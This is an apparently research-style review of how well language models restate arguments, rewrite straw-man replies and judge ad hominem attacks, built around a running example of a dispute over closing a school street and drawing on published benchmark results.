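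The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also the model GAAR uses. A human expert agreed with 89.2% of the 120 decisions they checked, and two other judge models also preferred GAAR, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the result. But the scores are relative, so they don't measure how many reconstructions the original arguer would accept. Language models wrote more than half of the 3,175 arguments, so those arguments have no human author who could be asked.

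Unstated premises are the hardest part of a reconstruction to judge without asking the arguer. They made up about 41% of the premises in an average GAAR reconstruction. Ana could hardly deny thinking the extra safety is worth the inconvenience, because her proposal makes little sense otherwise. A premise about exhaust fumes would also support her conclusion, but nothing she said commits her to it.

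The skill seems to be trainable. Ryu and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model first on GAAR's reconstructions and then on a test of choosing an argument's unstated premise. It answered 90.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 86.5% for the same model trained without the reconstructions.

### Reading an argument or remembering it

Another recent test raises the possibility that models sometimes reconstruct an argument from memory. For *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) took arguments from three encyclopedia articles on the main theories of ethics. They gave a model a passage from the article and either the premises or the conclusion of an argument, then asked it for the missing part. Another model compared the answers with a reference list.

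Twelve models had low F1 scores, between 0.39 and 0.51, but much of the shortfall came from the format. Models often listed three to six conclusions when the reference had one, and they lost credit for splitting a two-part claim into two correct halves. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to give, its F1 on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66. There is no human score for comparison, and the judge model agreed only moderately with a human rater (kappa of about 0.52).

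In the more revealing experiment, Kierans and colleagues removed the passage and gave the models only the premises. Scores barely fell and often rose, with Gemini 3.1 Pro gaining between 0.13 and 0.27. They conclude that the models had already learned these standard arguments and that the passage sometimes interfered. The models could also have inferred some conclusions from the premises, so memory may not fully explain the scores.

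If memory plays a large part, models should be good at restating famous views but less reliable with Ana's. A model trained on many arguments for closing streets outside schools could give the usual case of safety, cleaner air and more walking, whether or not she made it. Researchers could test this by giving models unusual arguments, such as one from a supporter of the closure who thinks the air quality benefits are exaggerated, and checking whether the restatements keep the unusual parts.

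### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic, which develops Claude, comes closest to asking for fair restatements. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) makes the ideological Turing test a standard for Claude, and explains passing it as "describing each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support". In the same sentence, Anthropic asks Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints on request. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, repeats the request for the "best case" in its passage on political topics but leaves out the ideological Turing test.

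In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, the equivalent document for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2025) asks the assistant to describe significant views fairly and to "present the strongest arguments for each position". The attention each view gets should depend on how widely it is accepted and how well evidence supports it. The assistant should also generally agree to argue for one side if a user asks, for example to argue that cities should limit buildings to three storeys.

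The strongest argument for a position isn't always the one its holders would recognise. Many parents might support a school street because the traffic frightens them, while the strongest case might rest on accident statistics they have never read. Anthropic asks for both the best case and a recognisable one, and these can conflict. In addition, both companies' rules are about positions on public questions, not about restating a single message like Ana's. For public questions, it is reasonable to gather the best arguments from anyone who has made them.

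Anthropic's published test instead measures whether a model responds equally well to requests from opposing political sides. It uses 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two replies in each pair are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Small differences between models mean little, because the Claude models ran with standing instructions that included the company's aims for political topics, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any.

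A model that caricatured both sides in equal detail might score well on this test, because no Democrat or Republican checks the replies. When Anthropic checked the grader against other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But consistent graders can still be wrong, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but never did what the user had asked.

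*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that, by OpenAI's own measure, GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than their predecessors, and under 0.01% of ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. Most ChatGPT conversations are presumably not about politics, so the second figure could be very low even if the model handled political questions badly.

A direct test would be fairly cheap to run. People would write a short argument, a model would restate it, and the writers would mark each claim in the restatement as something they said, implied or never said. They would also note anything missing. Asking only whether they liked the restatement wouldn't be enough, because writers might like a restatement that is better than their own argument.

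### Adding an argument Ana never made

People disagree about whether it is good practice to steel-man an opponent's argument, which means making it stronger than the opponent did. Suppose Ana's only stated reason for closing the street is that children would be safer. A model would be steel-manning her argument if it told Ben that she also wants the street closed because fewer idling engines would mean cleaner air at the gate.

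Defenders of steel-manning say that it helps people avoid rejecting a good policy just because an opponent argued for it badly. Ben might find that no child has been hurt on that street in 20 years and conclude that the closure is pointless. He would have answered Ana fairly, but the closure could still be a good idea if it made the air cleaner. If Ben sits on the city council and has to decide how to vote, he needs the best case for the closure, whoever thought of it.

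LessWrong's entry on the ideological Turing test describes the test as similar in motivation to steel-manning but different in how it works. Critics such as LessWrong writer Rob Bensinger object that steel-manning replaces the opponent's view with the restater's own. For example, Ana might have left out the air-quality benefit of a half-hour closure because she thinks it is trivial. If a model adds that benefit to strengthen her argument, and Ben then writes that her claim about air pollution is absurd, his reply is a straw man because she never made that claim.

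Ana and Ben may also disagree about what makes her plan stronger. Exempting residents from the closure would make the plan easier for Ben to accept, so a model helping him might treat the exemption as an improvement. Ana might see it as a serious weakness if most of the cars she worries about belong to residents. A model that improves her plan by Ben's standards can therefore present a compromise as her position, and she would then have to argue against a view attributed to her.

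The critics seem right about how to reply to a particular person, and the defenders seem right about how to decide what to do. Most of the trouble comes from attributing the added argument to someone who didn't make it. A model could avoid that by telling Ben, "Ana's reason is that children would be safer. Someone could also argue that the air would be cleaner, though she didn't mention it." Ben needs to answer only the first point when he replies to Ana, but he should answer both if he wants to persuade the council that the closure is a bad idea.

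## Can models rewrite a reply so that it answers the actual position?

Today's models can probably rewrite a reply to answer the actual position when they have both messages and clear instructions, but no published study seems to have tested this directly. The closest is a 2024 test in which GPT-4 corrected 88% of a small, mixed set of fallacies, with no separate result for straw men. Most other research on rewriting arguments measures whether the new version is more polite, coherent or persuasive. A reply can improve in all three respects and still attack a view the opponent doesn't hold.

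### What a good rewrite has to do

Ben's draft is "Ana wants to ban cars from the city, but people need them to get to work." A good rewrite of it would meet four conditions:

- It states Ana's position fairly, or at least implies nothing false about it.
- It answers that position, so the objection would count against her proposal if it were true.
- It keeps Ben's own point, which is about people driving to work.
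- It adds no facts that Ben and Ana didn't supply.

Here are four attempts.

| Rewrite | Fair to Ana? | Answers her? | Keeps Ben's point? | Nothing invented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "With respect to Ana, a citywide car ban would be hard on people who need to drive to work." | No | No | Yes | Only Ben's original error |
| "Ana wants the street by the school closed while children arrive, and that seems reasonable." | Yes | No, it agrees with her | No | It invents Ben's agreement |
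| "Closing the school street at drop-off would add ten minutes to hundreds of commutes." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it makes up the figures |
| "Ana wants the street by the school closed for the half hour when children arrive. If people drive that way to work, where will their cars go during that time?" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The version that only softens the tone may be worse than Ben's draft. He said outright that Ana wants a ban, which a reader could check or dispute. The polite version mentions the ban only in passing, so a reader who hasn't seen Ana's message could easily assume she wants one.

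The version that concedes her case describes the proposal accurately, but if Ben sends it without reading it closely, he will have endorsed a plan he opposes.

Asking where the cars will go applies Ben's worry about commuters to Ana's actual proposal. The "if" matters because Ben never said commuters use that street. Ana might reply that hardly any do, or that the next road has room for them, and either answer would move the discussion forward. If Ben knows commuters use the street, he can make the stronger claim that the closure would delay them.

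A good rewrite doesn't have to be polite. The reply "Fine, but where are the cars supposed to go for that half hour?" is curt but meets all four conditions.

### When nothing of the objection survives

Suppose Ben's only objection had been that people need cars to get home at night, after the buses stop. Once the model corrects his description of Ana's closure, he has no objection left, because the closure ends long before the buses stop. If the model must still return a rewritten reply, it can only keep part of the straw man or supply a new objection that Ben may not believe.

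The model should instead tell him, "Ana is only asking for half an hour in the morning, so this wouldn't affect anyone driving home at night. Does anything about the morning closure worry you?" Ben might think of another objection, drop the reply, or find that he doesn't mind the closure. He could also use his point about night buses with someone who does want a citywide ban.

Ben might also say that he expects the school closure to lead to wider restrictions. This could be what he meant all along, and he can argue it openly: "I'm worried that the city will extend this to other streets." He would need evidence for this prediction, but he wouldn't be claiming that Ana wants the extension. A model can't know whether Ben holds this view without asking him, so it shouldn't add it to his reply unprompted.

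### Correcting a fallacy on request

The closest thing to a direct test is the "modification" task in the *Reason from Fallacy* dataset (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The dataset is based on 67 simple statements, such as "Michael had dinner at an Italian restaurant". GPT-4 turned each statement into 12 short texts, each with a different type of fallacy, and a logician and three graduate students checked the 804 results. In the modification task, a model receives one of these texts with an instruction to rewrite it without any fallacy.

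The example printed for this task is a straw man that includes both speakers. Person A says that the garden needs watering. Person B replies, "So you're saying we should neglect everything else and just focus on the garden?" A model therefore has both the original position and the reply to compare.

Li and colleagues judged the answers to 50 randomly chosen items by hand.

| Model | Fallacies corrected |
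|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 46% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50% |
| Vicuna-13B | 56% |
| ChatGPT | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 88% |

GPT-4's score is impressive for an old model, although GPT-4 had the advantage of working on texts it had written itself. But 50 items spread over 12 types of fallacy would include only about four straw men. GPT-4 failed on six items, so it could have failed on every straw man and still scored 88%.

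Straw men may have been harder than average, at least for the weaker models. Li and colleagues report Vicuna-13B's scores by fallacy on their four other tasks, which are multiple choice. When it had to pick from four options the text that contained a named fallacy, it was right for 25% of the straw men, its lowest score for any fallacy and about what guessing would give. It also scored below the 50% expected from guessing when it had to choose which of two conclusions (42%) or which of two premises (39%) would produce a straw man.

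The task also requires less than Ben needs. All the model has to do is remove the fallacy, and in the garden example it could do so in at least three ways:

- Person B says, "All right, let's water it." The fallacy is gone, but so is any objection.
- Person B asks, "Do we have time, with everything else there is to do?" This keeps the apparent worry about other jobs and answers what Person A said.
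- Person A says, "We should drop everything and water the garden", and Person B's reply stays the same. The reply is now fair because the model has changed the original position to match it.

All three would satisfy the instruction, but only the question about time would help Person B. The last would be absurd in a real dispute, because Ben can't edit Ana's message. A test of rewriting would have to allow changes only to Ben's message.

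Li and colleagues also found that training models to recognise fallacies helped them correct fallacies. They fine-tuned models on 60 examples from each of the multiple-choice tasks, mixed with ordinary conversations, and every model they tried got better at modification without having been trained on it. This fits the idea that models sometimes fail to correct a text because they don't understand what is wrong with it. For example, a model that can't tell that Person B has exaggerated would be unlikely to fix the exaggeration.

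### Generating arguments with fewer fallacies

Another approach is to train a model to avoid fallacies when it writes. Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, did this with two small open models, Llama-2 (7B) and Mistral (7B). Their method has three steps:

1. The model learns from 1,968 short human arguments to write an argument when given a topic and a side.
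2. ChatGPT writes four fallacious counterparts to each argument, which gives 7,872 pairs of a sound and a fallacious argument.
3. The model trains on the pairs to prefer the sound argument, and at the same time learns to name the fallacy in the other one.

Ordinary preference training includes only the first half of the third step. The researchers added the naming task because models trained without it kept producing the same few fallacies. They combine the two parts as:

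total loss = preference loss + 0.3 × naming loss

Training lowers the total loss, which pushes the model to get both parts right. Within the naming loss, each fallacy counts in proportion to how common it is in the training pairs. The pairs follow the mix of fallacies in LOGIC, where straw men make up about 6% of the texts and faulty generalisations 18%. Misnaming straw men therefore added only about a third as much to the loss as misnaming faulty generalisations.

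GPT-4 then checked the models' arguments on 400 test topics for fallacies. The share containing a fallacy fell from 34.5% after the first step to 17% after the full training for Llama-2, and from 32.5% to 19.5% for Mistral. Most of the improvement came from fewer faulty generalisations.

None of this shows any improvement on straw men, because GPT-4 found none before or after training. If the training pairs matched the mix in LOGIC, around 450 of them contained a straw man, but the measured rate was already zero and couldn't fall. This is probably because the model is given only a topic and a side and writes 5 to 20 words, with no opponent's statement to misrepresent. It could still invent an opponent, as in a hollow man, but that is unlikely in such a short argument. GPT-4 may also have missed a few straw men.

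A model trained this way might write a sound argument against closing the school street. But the model would choose which argument to make, so it might write about the cost of barriers when Ben cares about commuters.

Prompting alone also reduced fallacies. In a preliminary test on 100 topics, Mouchel and colleagues gave models with no additional training a definition of logical fallacies and two examples, and told them not to commit any. Llama-2's fallacy rate fell from 55% to 21%, and ChatGPT's from 21% to 14%. Someone asking for a rewrite could reasonably define the straw man in the prompt too, though this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

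There is better evidence that a model can repair an argument's reasoning without changing its conclusion. For their study of false alarms, Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write sound counterparts to fallacious comments. They told it which pattern of reasoning to use and which question the fallacy had left unanswered. A second model, DeepSeek, checked the counterparts written for the CoCoLoFa dataset. It kept 655, discarding 124 for departing from the required pattern and only four for reversing the conclusion.

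So Gemini rarely switched sides, by DeepSeek's judgment. However, it is easier to preserve an argument's conclusion than the reason behind it. Ben could conclude that the city shouldn't close the street because of commuters or because of cost. Gemini also wrote each argument from scratch, following detailed instructions about the fault, and none of the faults was a straw man.

### What models change when they improve an argument

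Users are more likely to ask a chatbot to improve a reply than to correct a named fallacy. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) studied such requests by having six models improve student essays and very short texts called microtexts. They compared each result with the original on 57 measures. Fourteen concern word choice, 15 sentence structure and 22 meaning in a broad sense, including sentiment. Four count claims and premises, and two are ratings of persuasiveness and coherence.

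Two of the models produced barely legible text, so the findings cover only the other four: two Phi-3 models, OLMo-7B and a 70B version of Llama 3.1. These shortened the essays by 5% to 37% on average, used longer words, and often merged sentences. Persuasiveness and coherence rose almost everywhere, though persuasiveness fell slightly for OLMo on two sets of texts. Language models gave those ratings, but two human reviewers, who didn't know which version was which, also preferred the improved text 79% of the time. The reviewers agreed on only about 66% of the texts.

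Merging and shortening could help or harm a reply like Ben's. Shortening a wordy draft could make its main point easier to see and answer. But a fair restatement often depends on small qualifications, such as "for half an hour", which are easy to lose when two sentences become one. The number of sentences classed as premises fell by about 2.5 to 9 per essay. Huber and Niklaus think the models were merging premises with claims, which is plausible because their classifier gives each sentence only one label. We can't tell from the count how many reasons were lost altogether.

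Ben's reply is only one sentence long, so the results for the microtexts may be more relevant. The models lengthened those by about 40%, apparently by adding detail. In a rewrite of Ben's reply, extra detail could easily include facts he never supplied. The researchers found a similar problem in a sample of Llama 3.1's essays, where the model added made-up references if the original cited any.

Huber and Niklaus also found a weak argument that Llama 3.1 neither explained nor removed. One student had claimed that GPS trackers could confuse self-driving cars into driving down stairs. They concluded that the model didn't appear to check the logic of the arguments. If it treated Ben's draft the same way, it would only make his sentence about banning cars from the city smoother.

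The study can't show whether it would, because Huber and Niklaus deliberately left out dialogues. Every text was one person's argument, with no opponent's message to compare it with. The models it tested are also well behind today's best, which may flag strange claims more often.

### Politeness at the expense of content

An older line of research has models rewrite offensive or overheated arguments so that people can post them without poisoning the discussion. It is useful here because the researchers measured how much of the original meaning survived. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, started from a version of LLaMA, an early open model. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn a higher score, called the reward. Leaving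 out a term that kept the model from moving too far from its starting version, the reward was:

reward = α × similarity + (1 − α) × appropriateness

The similarity score measures how close the rewrite is to the writer's draft. The appropriateness score comes from a classifier trained on human judgments about problems such as excessive emotion, hostility and unclear reasoning. The weight α sets how much each score counts. A model can raise its appropriateness score by deleting anything that might offend, but this lowers its similarity score, so the researchers trained four versions with different balances between the two. They also paid people to rewrite the same 225 arguments.

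Other people then rated how well each rewrite kept the meaning, from 1 to 5, and compared rewrites in pairs for overall quality and appropriateness. The last column gives the resulting average rank, where 1 is best and 6 is worst.

| Version | Passed the appropriateness classifier | Meaning kept | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for appropriateness only | 96% | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| Appropriateness weighted more | 93% | 2.96 | 2.43 |
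| Human rewrites | 77% | 3.48 | 3.18 |
| Equal weights | 83% | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| No reinforcement learning | 62% | 4.17 | 4.32 |
| Similarity weighted more | 37% | 4.75 | 5.15 |

Readers' order of preference was almost exactly the reverse of how well each version kept the meaning, with the least faithful version first and the most faithful last. This is partly because the researchers asked about appropriateness, and the faithful rewrites were often still rude. The researchers also point out that they consulted only readers, and that the writers might have chosen differently.

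Some readers commented that the favourite version occasionally reversed or neutralised a writer's stance, either by changing a single word such as "not" or by adding counterarguments and concluding that both sides had a point. Short arguments seemed especially prone to this. Ziegenbein and colleagues suggest that when an argument consists of one offensive, irrelevant sentence, deleting it may be better than rewriting it. The same reasoning applies to a straw man that leaves no objection once the misrepresentation is corrected, provided the writer decides whether to delete it.

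One of their printed examples shows how a rewrite can change a reply's tone but keep the view it attributes to the other side. In a debate about abortion, the writer asks people who bring up rape whether they would cut off a broken arm because it reminded them of a fight, and tells anyone who would to see a psychiatrist. The rewrite drops the insult and the capital letters but keeps the comparison, so it still implies that the other side wants to allow abortion after rape in order to remove a reminder of the rape. If nobody in the discussion had given that reason, the rewrite is still a straw man.

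In a follow-up, *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth tried to keep more of the writer's meaning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to suggest small edits that a writer can accept or reject one at a time. Training rewarded an edit only if the sentence stayed close to its original meaning, remained fluent, and changed in a way typical of human editors.

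After a single round of editing, the classifier labelled 42% of the inappropriate arguments as acceptable. The researchers then fed the output back in until it stopped improving, which took 11 rounds. The share of acceptable arguments rose by 24 percentage points, but similarity to the original fell from about 0.74 to 0.50, where 1 means identical. Each edit changed the text only slightly, so the drift came from small changes adding up. Even so, readers who compared four versions for overall quality ranked the eleventh-round version first 82% of the time.

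Newer models faced the same trade-off. With the same prompt and no special training, GPT-5 made 62% of the arguments acceptable with a similarity of 0.63, and Gemini 2.5 made 51% acceptable with a similarity of 0.68. Someone who keeps asking a chatbot to make a reply "a bit nicer" may therefore end up with a text that people like but that no longer makes the original point. Comparing each new version with the first draft would catch this better than comparing it with the previous version.

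Separate suggestions would give Ben more control, but they don't suit straw men well, because the false attribution and the attack on it depend on each other. If he accepts an edit that corrects his description of what Ana wants but rejects one that narrows his objection to the half hour, his reply will describe her proposal accurately and then fail to answer it. A tool should probably offer those two changes together.

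### Why better scores don't show that the reply answers Ana

The scores for coherence, tone and persuasion in these studies don't depend on what the opponent said. Coherence measures how well the parts of a reply fit together. "A citywide ban would be hard on commuters, so the city should reject it" is coherent whether or not Ana proposed a citywide ban. Tone covers how Ben speaks to or about Ana, and he can be polite while arguing against a proposal she never made.

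Persuasiveness is a reply's effect on its readers, many of whom won't have seen Ana's message. In *Improving Argument Effectiveness Across Ideologies using Instruction-tuned Large Language Models* (El Baff, Al Khatib and colleagues, 2024), models rewrote ineffective arguments to work better on readers with a particular ideology, and both human and model judges clearly preferred the rewrites. If readers already suspect that campaigners like Ana want to ban cars, the most effective version of Ben's reply might be one that says she wants to ban them.

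Ben's reply would be fair if Ana had called for a citywide ban, but she didn't. A score that would be the same whether or not she had called for one does not measure whether he answered her.

Adding a score for similarity to the draft doesn't solve this and can make it worse. Suppose the polite version of Ben's straw man gets 0.8 for similarity and 0.9 for appropriateness, while the question about where the cars will go gets 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the rewards are:

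- Polite straw man: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85
- Question about the cars: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. The false claim about Ana is part of Ben's draft, so removing it makes the rewrite less similar to the draft. A suitable reward would compare the view that the rewrite attributes to Ana with her message, and compare only the objection with Ben's draft.

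Some recent studies do give the model both messages. In one condition of *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), the prompt contains a vaccine-sceptical post, a user's draft reply and an instruction to make the draft "more persuasive and effective". It has no instruction to check whether the draft describes the post correctly. It also limits the output to the rewritten text, so a model that followed the prompt couldn't warn the user that they had objected to a claim the post didn't make.

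A prompt in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026) is closer to what Ben needs. The model receives a whole conversation and must revise the last message to address another participant's concerns, acknowledge misunderstandings and avoid false claims. But it must also gently guide that participant towards a more positive or neutral stance. The study uses these revisions to examine how a language model's simulation of someone's stance shifts, which doesn't show whether the revised message represents that person fairly.

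Researchers could turn either arrangement into the missing test by changing the instructions and the judges. The person who wrote the original post would judge whether the rewrite describes the post fairly and whether it answers it. The person who wrote the draft would judge whether the rewrite still makes their point, and a third person would look for facts that appear in neither text. Researchers should report these four results separately, because an average could hide a model that always describes the opponent's position correctly but always concedes the argument. Some of the drafts should be fair replies that need no correction. Others should have no argument left once the misrepresentation is corrected, so that the right response is to tell the user this.

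## Do models steer arguments towards substance even when something else is at issue?

Models may steer towards substance in some disputes where something else is at issue, but no published study seems to have tested this. The nearest evidence is mixed and comes from other tasks, such as weighing a speaker's motives, replying to personal attacks and editing essays.

Correcting a straw man means rewriting a reply so that it answers what the opponent proposed. Textbooks similarly advise people to answer an opponent's claim instead of attacking the opponent. A model could learn this lesson too broadly and steer every dispute towards the substance (the claim in dispute and the reasons for it), even when people need to settle whether a speaker is honest or whether somebody quoted them correctly.

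Singh's fallacy detector made this kind of mistake when it flagged fair concerns about research funding as ad hominem. A chatbot that did the same would presumably advise the user to drop the concern. But *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found scientific work less credible once they learned that it was privately funded.

### When a speaker's character matters

Walton pairs the ad hominem with critical questions that help a judge decide whether a particular attack is fair. *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) summarises these as whether the accusation is true and whether it is relevant to the specific claim. Scientific American's *Character Attacks* puts the relevance question more plainly: how pertinent is the person's past to what they are claiming, or to their expertise?

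In *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, Aikin (2025) distinguishes between taking someone's word for a claim and judging an argument that everyone can inspect. When we take someone's word, we rely on their competence, sincerity and fairness, so a fault in any of these weakens the support for the claim. We don't need their word if we can inspect the argument ourselves, so a valid proof is still valid even if a liar wrote it.

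Even when a speaker's character is relevant, it affects how far we should trust their claim, not whether the claim is true. Someone with a conflict of interest may be right, but Aikin recommends looking for another source before accepting what they say.

Some cases fall in between. An argument may look strong because its author left out contrary evidence, and a listener who can't check for omissions has to rely on the author's good faith. The philosopher Heather Battaly reports that much of the recent literature accepts that character is relevant in this way, while agreeing that it has no effect on whether an argument is valid.

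### A motive against a sum

Suppose Ana tells the council that closing the school street would delay drivers only slightly. The city's published count shows 120 cars there in the half hour, and the detour takes two minutes, so the total delay is four hours. Ben drafts this reply: "Ana has two children at that school, so of course her figures look good."

A model that tells Ben to drop the remark and check the figures gives him good advice. The remark is true, but it doesn't affect the product of 120 and two. Ben can look up the count and time the detour himself. If the detour takes six minutes in the morning traffic, the total is 12 hours, and he has a much better objection than his first one.

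Ana's stake in the closure gives Ben a reason to check whether she picked a count that favours her case, perhaps one from a school holiday. But his reply should present what he finds, not her stake.

### A record of fabrication against "trust my data"

Carl, a road-safety consultant, tells the council that closures like this one cut injuries by 40% in the cities he studied. He hasn't published the study and asks councillors to trust his data. Ben drafts: "Carl's former university found that he made up results in two earlier studies. We shouldn't rely on this one."

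Ben can't see the data and Carl has offered only his word, so Carl's record of fabrication is the most relevant thing anyone could mention. It would be bad advice to tell Ben to focus on the data and leave that record out. If he deletes it, he has almost nothing to say about the 40%, and the councillors may accept a figure they have good reason to doubt.

A model could still improve the draft. It should ask Ben for the university's finding, because the objection depends on the accusation being true. It should also stop him from arguing that "Carl faked his results, so closures don't reduce injuries", which would be a fallacy because closures may reduce injuries whatever Carl has done. A fair version would be "Carl's university found that he invented results in two earlier studies, so the council shouldn't use this figure until someone independent has confirmed it."

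Publishing the spreadsheet wouldn't fully solve the problem, because someone who invents results can invent a spreadsheet too. Hospital or police records would be better evidence, since they don't depend on Carl.

### A complaint about a misquotation

Ana writes to Ben: "You told the council that I want to ban cars from the city. I never said that. Please correct it." Ben asks a model to draft a reply, and the model writes: "Thanks for getting in touch. What matters most is finding a solution that keeps children safe and lets people get to work."

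This is courteous and on the topic of the street, but it doesn't answer Ana's complaint. She has made a factual claim about her own words, and Ben can either accept it or show that it is wrong. He might write, "You're right. You proposed closing one street for half an hour, and I'll tell the council so." If she did call for a citywide ban last week, he can quote her. Then he can go back to the commuters.

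Walton's questions about character don't help here, because Ana hasn't attacked Ben's character. The mistake is to assume that only the policy can be worth discussing. Redirecting the discussion to the policy leaves Ben's straw man uncorrected, because the council still has the wrong description of Ana's proposal.

Similarly, if Ana asks a model to strengthen her complaint, it might make a better case for the closure but leave out her request for a correction.

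People sometimes use a complaint about wording to avoid a good objection. If Ben had written "25 minutes" instead of "half an hour", Ana could not reasonably refuse to discuss commuters until he fixed it. A model should therefore check whether the misquotation affects the argument, as the citywide ban obviously does.

Researchers could test redirection with pairs of such cases. Ben's remark about Carl's record would stay the same, but in one version Carl would say "trust my data" and in the other he would present a sum that anyone can check. To pass, a model would have to steer towards the substance in the second version but not in the first.

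### Answering a different question

Some users have described similar failures. In *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, Larson argues that models often reason well about the wrong question. For example, a user says that a biopsy confirmed a skin cancer and wants to know what follows, but the model keeps asking whether there was a diagnosis. Larson attributes this to training that rewards caution. The paper is an opinion essay and reports no test of the behaviour or its cause.

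Dennis Kennedy's blog has a closer example. When he told Claude that it was making a personal attack on an author, Claude turned the conversation to the formal definition of "attack". This is much like Ben's dodge in his answer to Ana, except that it led to a quarrel about words instead of to the substance. The description comes from a list of 20 failings that Claude wrote at Kennedy's request after a long argument, so it isn't a reliable record of what happened. The list also includes the opposite failing, discrediting an argument by criticising its author's incentives.

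De Wynter and Yuan's *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* provides more systematic evidence that a model can reply fluently with a poor grasp of the dispute. In their debates between people and models, the models were coherent and persuasive enough to change minds, but they could not show that they understood deeper features such as the quality of an argument.

### Can models weigh a speaker's motives?

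To give good advice about Carl, a model must be able to consider who is speaking. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this when they judge recommendations.

In one experiment, a person recommends a product or treatment, and the model rates how good it is. The researchers varied how close the speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker stood to gain. They compared the ratings with a mathematical model of a sensible listener, in which the speaker chooses what to say according to

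joint reward = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain

The number λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. Suppose a product is worth nothing to the listener and earns the speaker 100. A speaker with a λ of 0.9 gets a joint reward of 10 from selling it, and one with a λ of 0.1 gets 90. The second speaker has a much stronger reason to recommend a useless product, so a sensible listener trusts that recommendation less.

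Four large models came close to this standard, with average correlations of 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Reasoning models did worse. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it was the listener but −0.14 when it was advising a user, so its advice took essentially no account of the speaker's trustworthiness or incentives.

The good results did not carry over to real advertising. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B the transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and asked them about the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and the value of the deal to the channel. The correlations between the models' quality ratings and the listener model's predictions from their other answers were all below 0.2, and several were around zero. Every speaker was paid, so the incentives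 probably varied less than in the invented examples, which would lower the correlations somewhat.

Adding one sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised all 12 correlations, but the highest was only 0.31. The models also did better with short transcripts than with long ones. If the same is true of arguments, a model would probably recognise why Carl's record matters when Ben explains it in two sentences, but might miss it in a long thread. Ben could ask directly whether the record affects how much the council should trust the figure.

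Models may also rate people's motives too favourably. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports this bias in a comparison of how people, Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models rated the motives behind someone's behaviour. A model with this bias could mistake a justified accusation for an unfair one. However, the study didn't test advice about what to say.

### Replies to attacks in presidential debates

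Gajewska and colleagues ran the most detailed study of how models handle attacks on character. They took 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked another's character and the other answered, then had five models answer the same attacks. In one condition the model answered as a generic debater, and in the other it had a persona, with background from Wikipedia about the candidate under attack and an instruction to speak as that candidate.

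The researchers sorted the answers into three types. Their example, adapted from a 2016 debate, starts with Donald Trump saying that Hillary Clinton lacks the stamina to be president.

- A rebuttal gives evidence against the accusation. Clinton cites how much she travelled in office.
- An undercutter denies that the accusation supports the conclusion. She might say that a president needs judgement more than stamina.
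- A counterattack targets the attacker's own character. She calls Trump a corrupt liar.

To explain why a counterattack can work, they use a formula for whether an audience accepts argument A from speaker X:

Accept(A) = LogicalStatus(A) × Ethos(X)

Gajewska and colleagues score ethos, the speaker's credibility, as either 1 or 0. They adapted the idea from Walton's *Ethotic arguments and fallacies* (1999), which described a credibility rating that arguments can raise or lower. If we treat the logical status as 1 or 0 too, Trump's argument starts at 1 × 1 = 1. Clinton's travel record defeats it on the evidence, giving 0 × 1 = 0. Her counterattack destroys his credibility without challenging the evidence, giving 1 × 0 = 0. In both cases, the audience rejects his argument.

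The formula may describe how audiences behave, but it is a poor guide to how they should behave. It works for Carl's claim, which has no support apart from his credibility. But it also implies that the council should reject Ana's sum, 120 times two equals 240, if Ben persuades them that she is dishonest, and that if two candidates discredit each other, the audience should reject everything either of them says.

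The table shows how people and models replied. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the generic debater and the second for the persona.

| Who replied | Rebuttal | Undercutter | Counterattack on character |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 61%, 75% | 27%, 7% | 12%, 18% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 57%, 64% | 19%, 10% | 24%, 26% |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 70%, 91% | 27%, 7% | 3%, 2% |
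| GPT 5.1 | 75%, 77% | 12%, 9% | 13%, 13% |
| Grok 4.1 reasoning | 72%, 71% | 5%, 4% | 23%, 25% |
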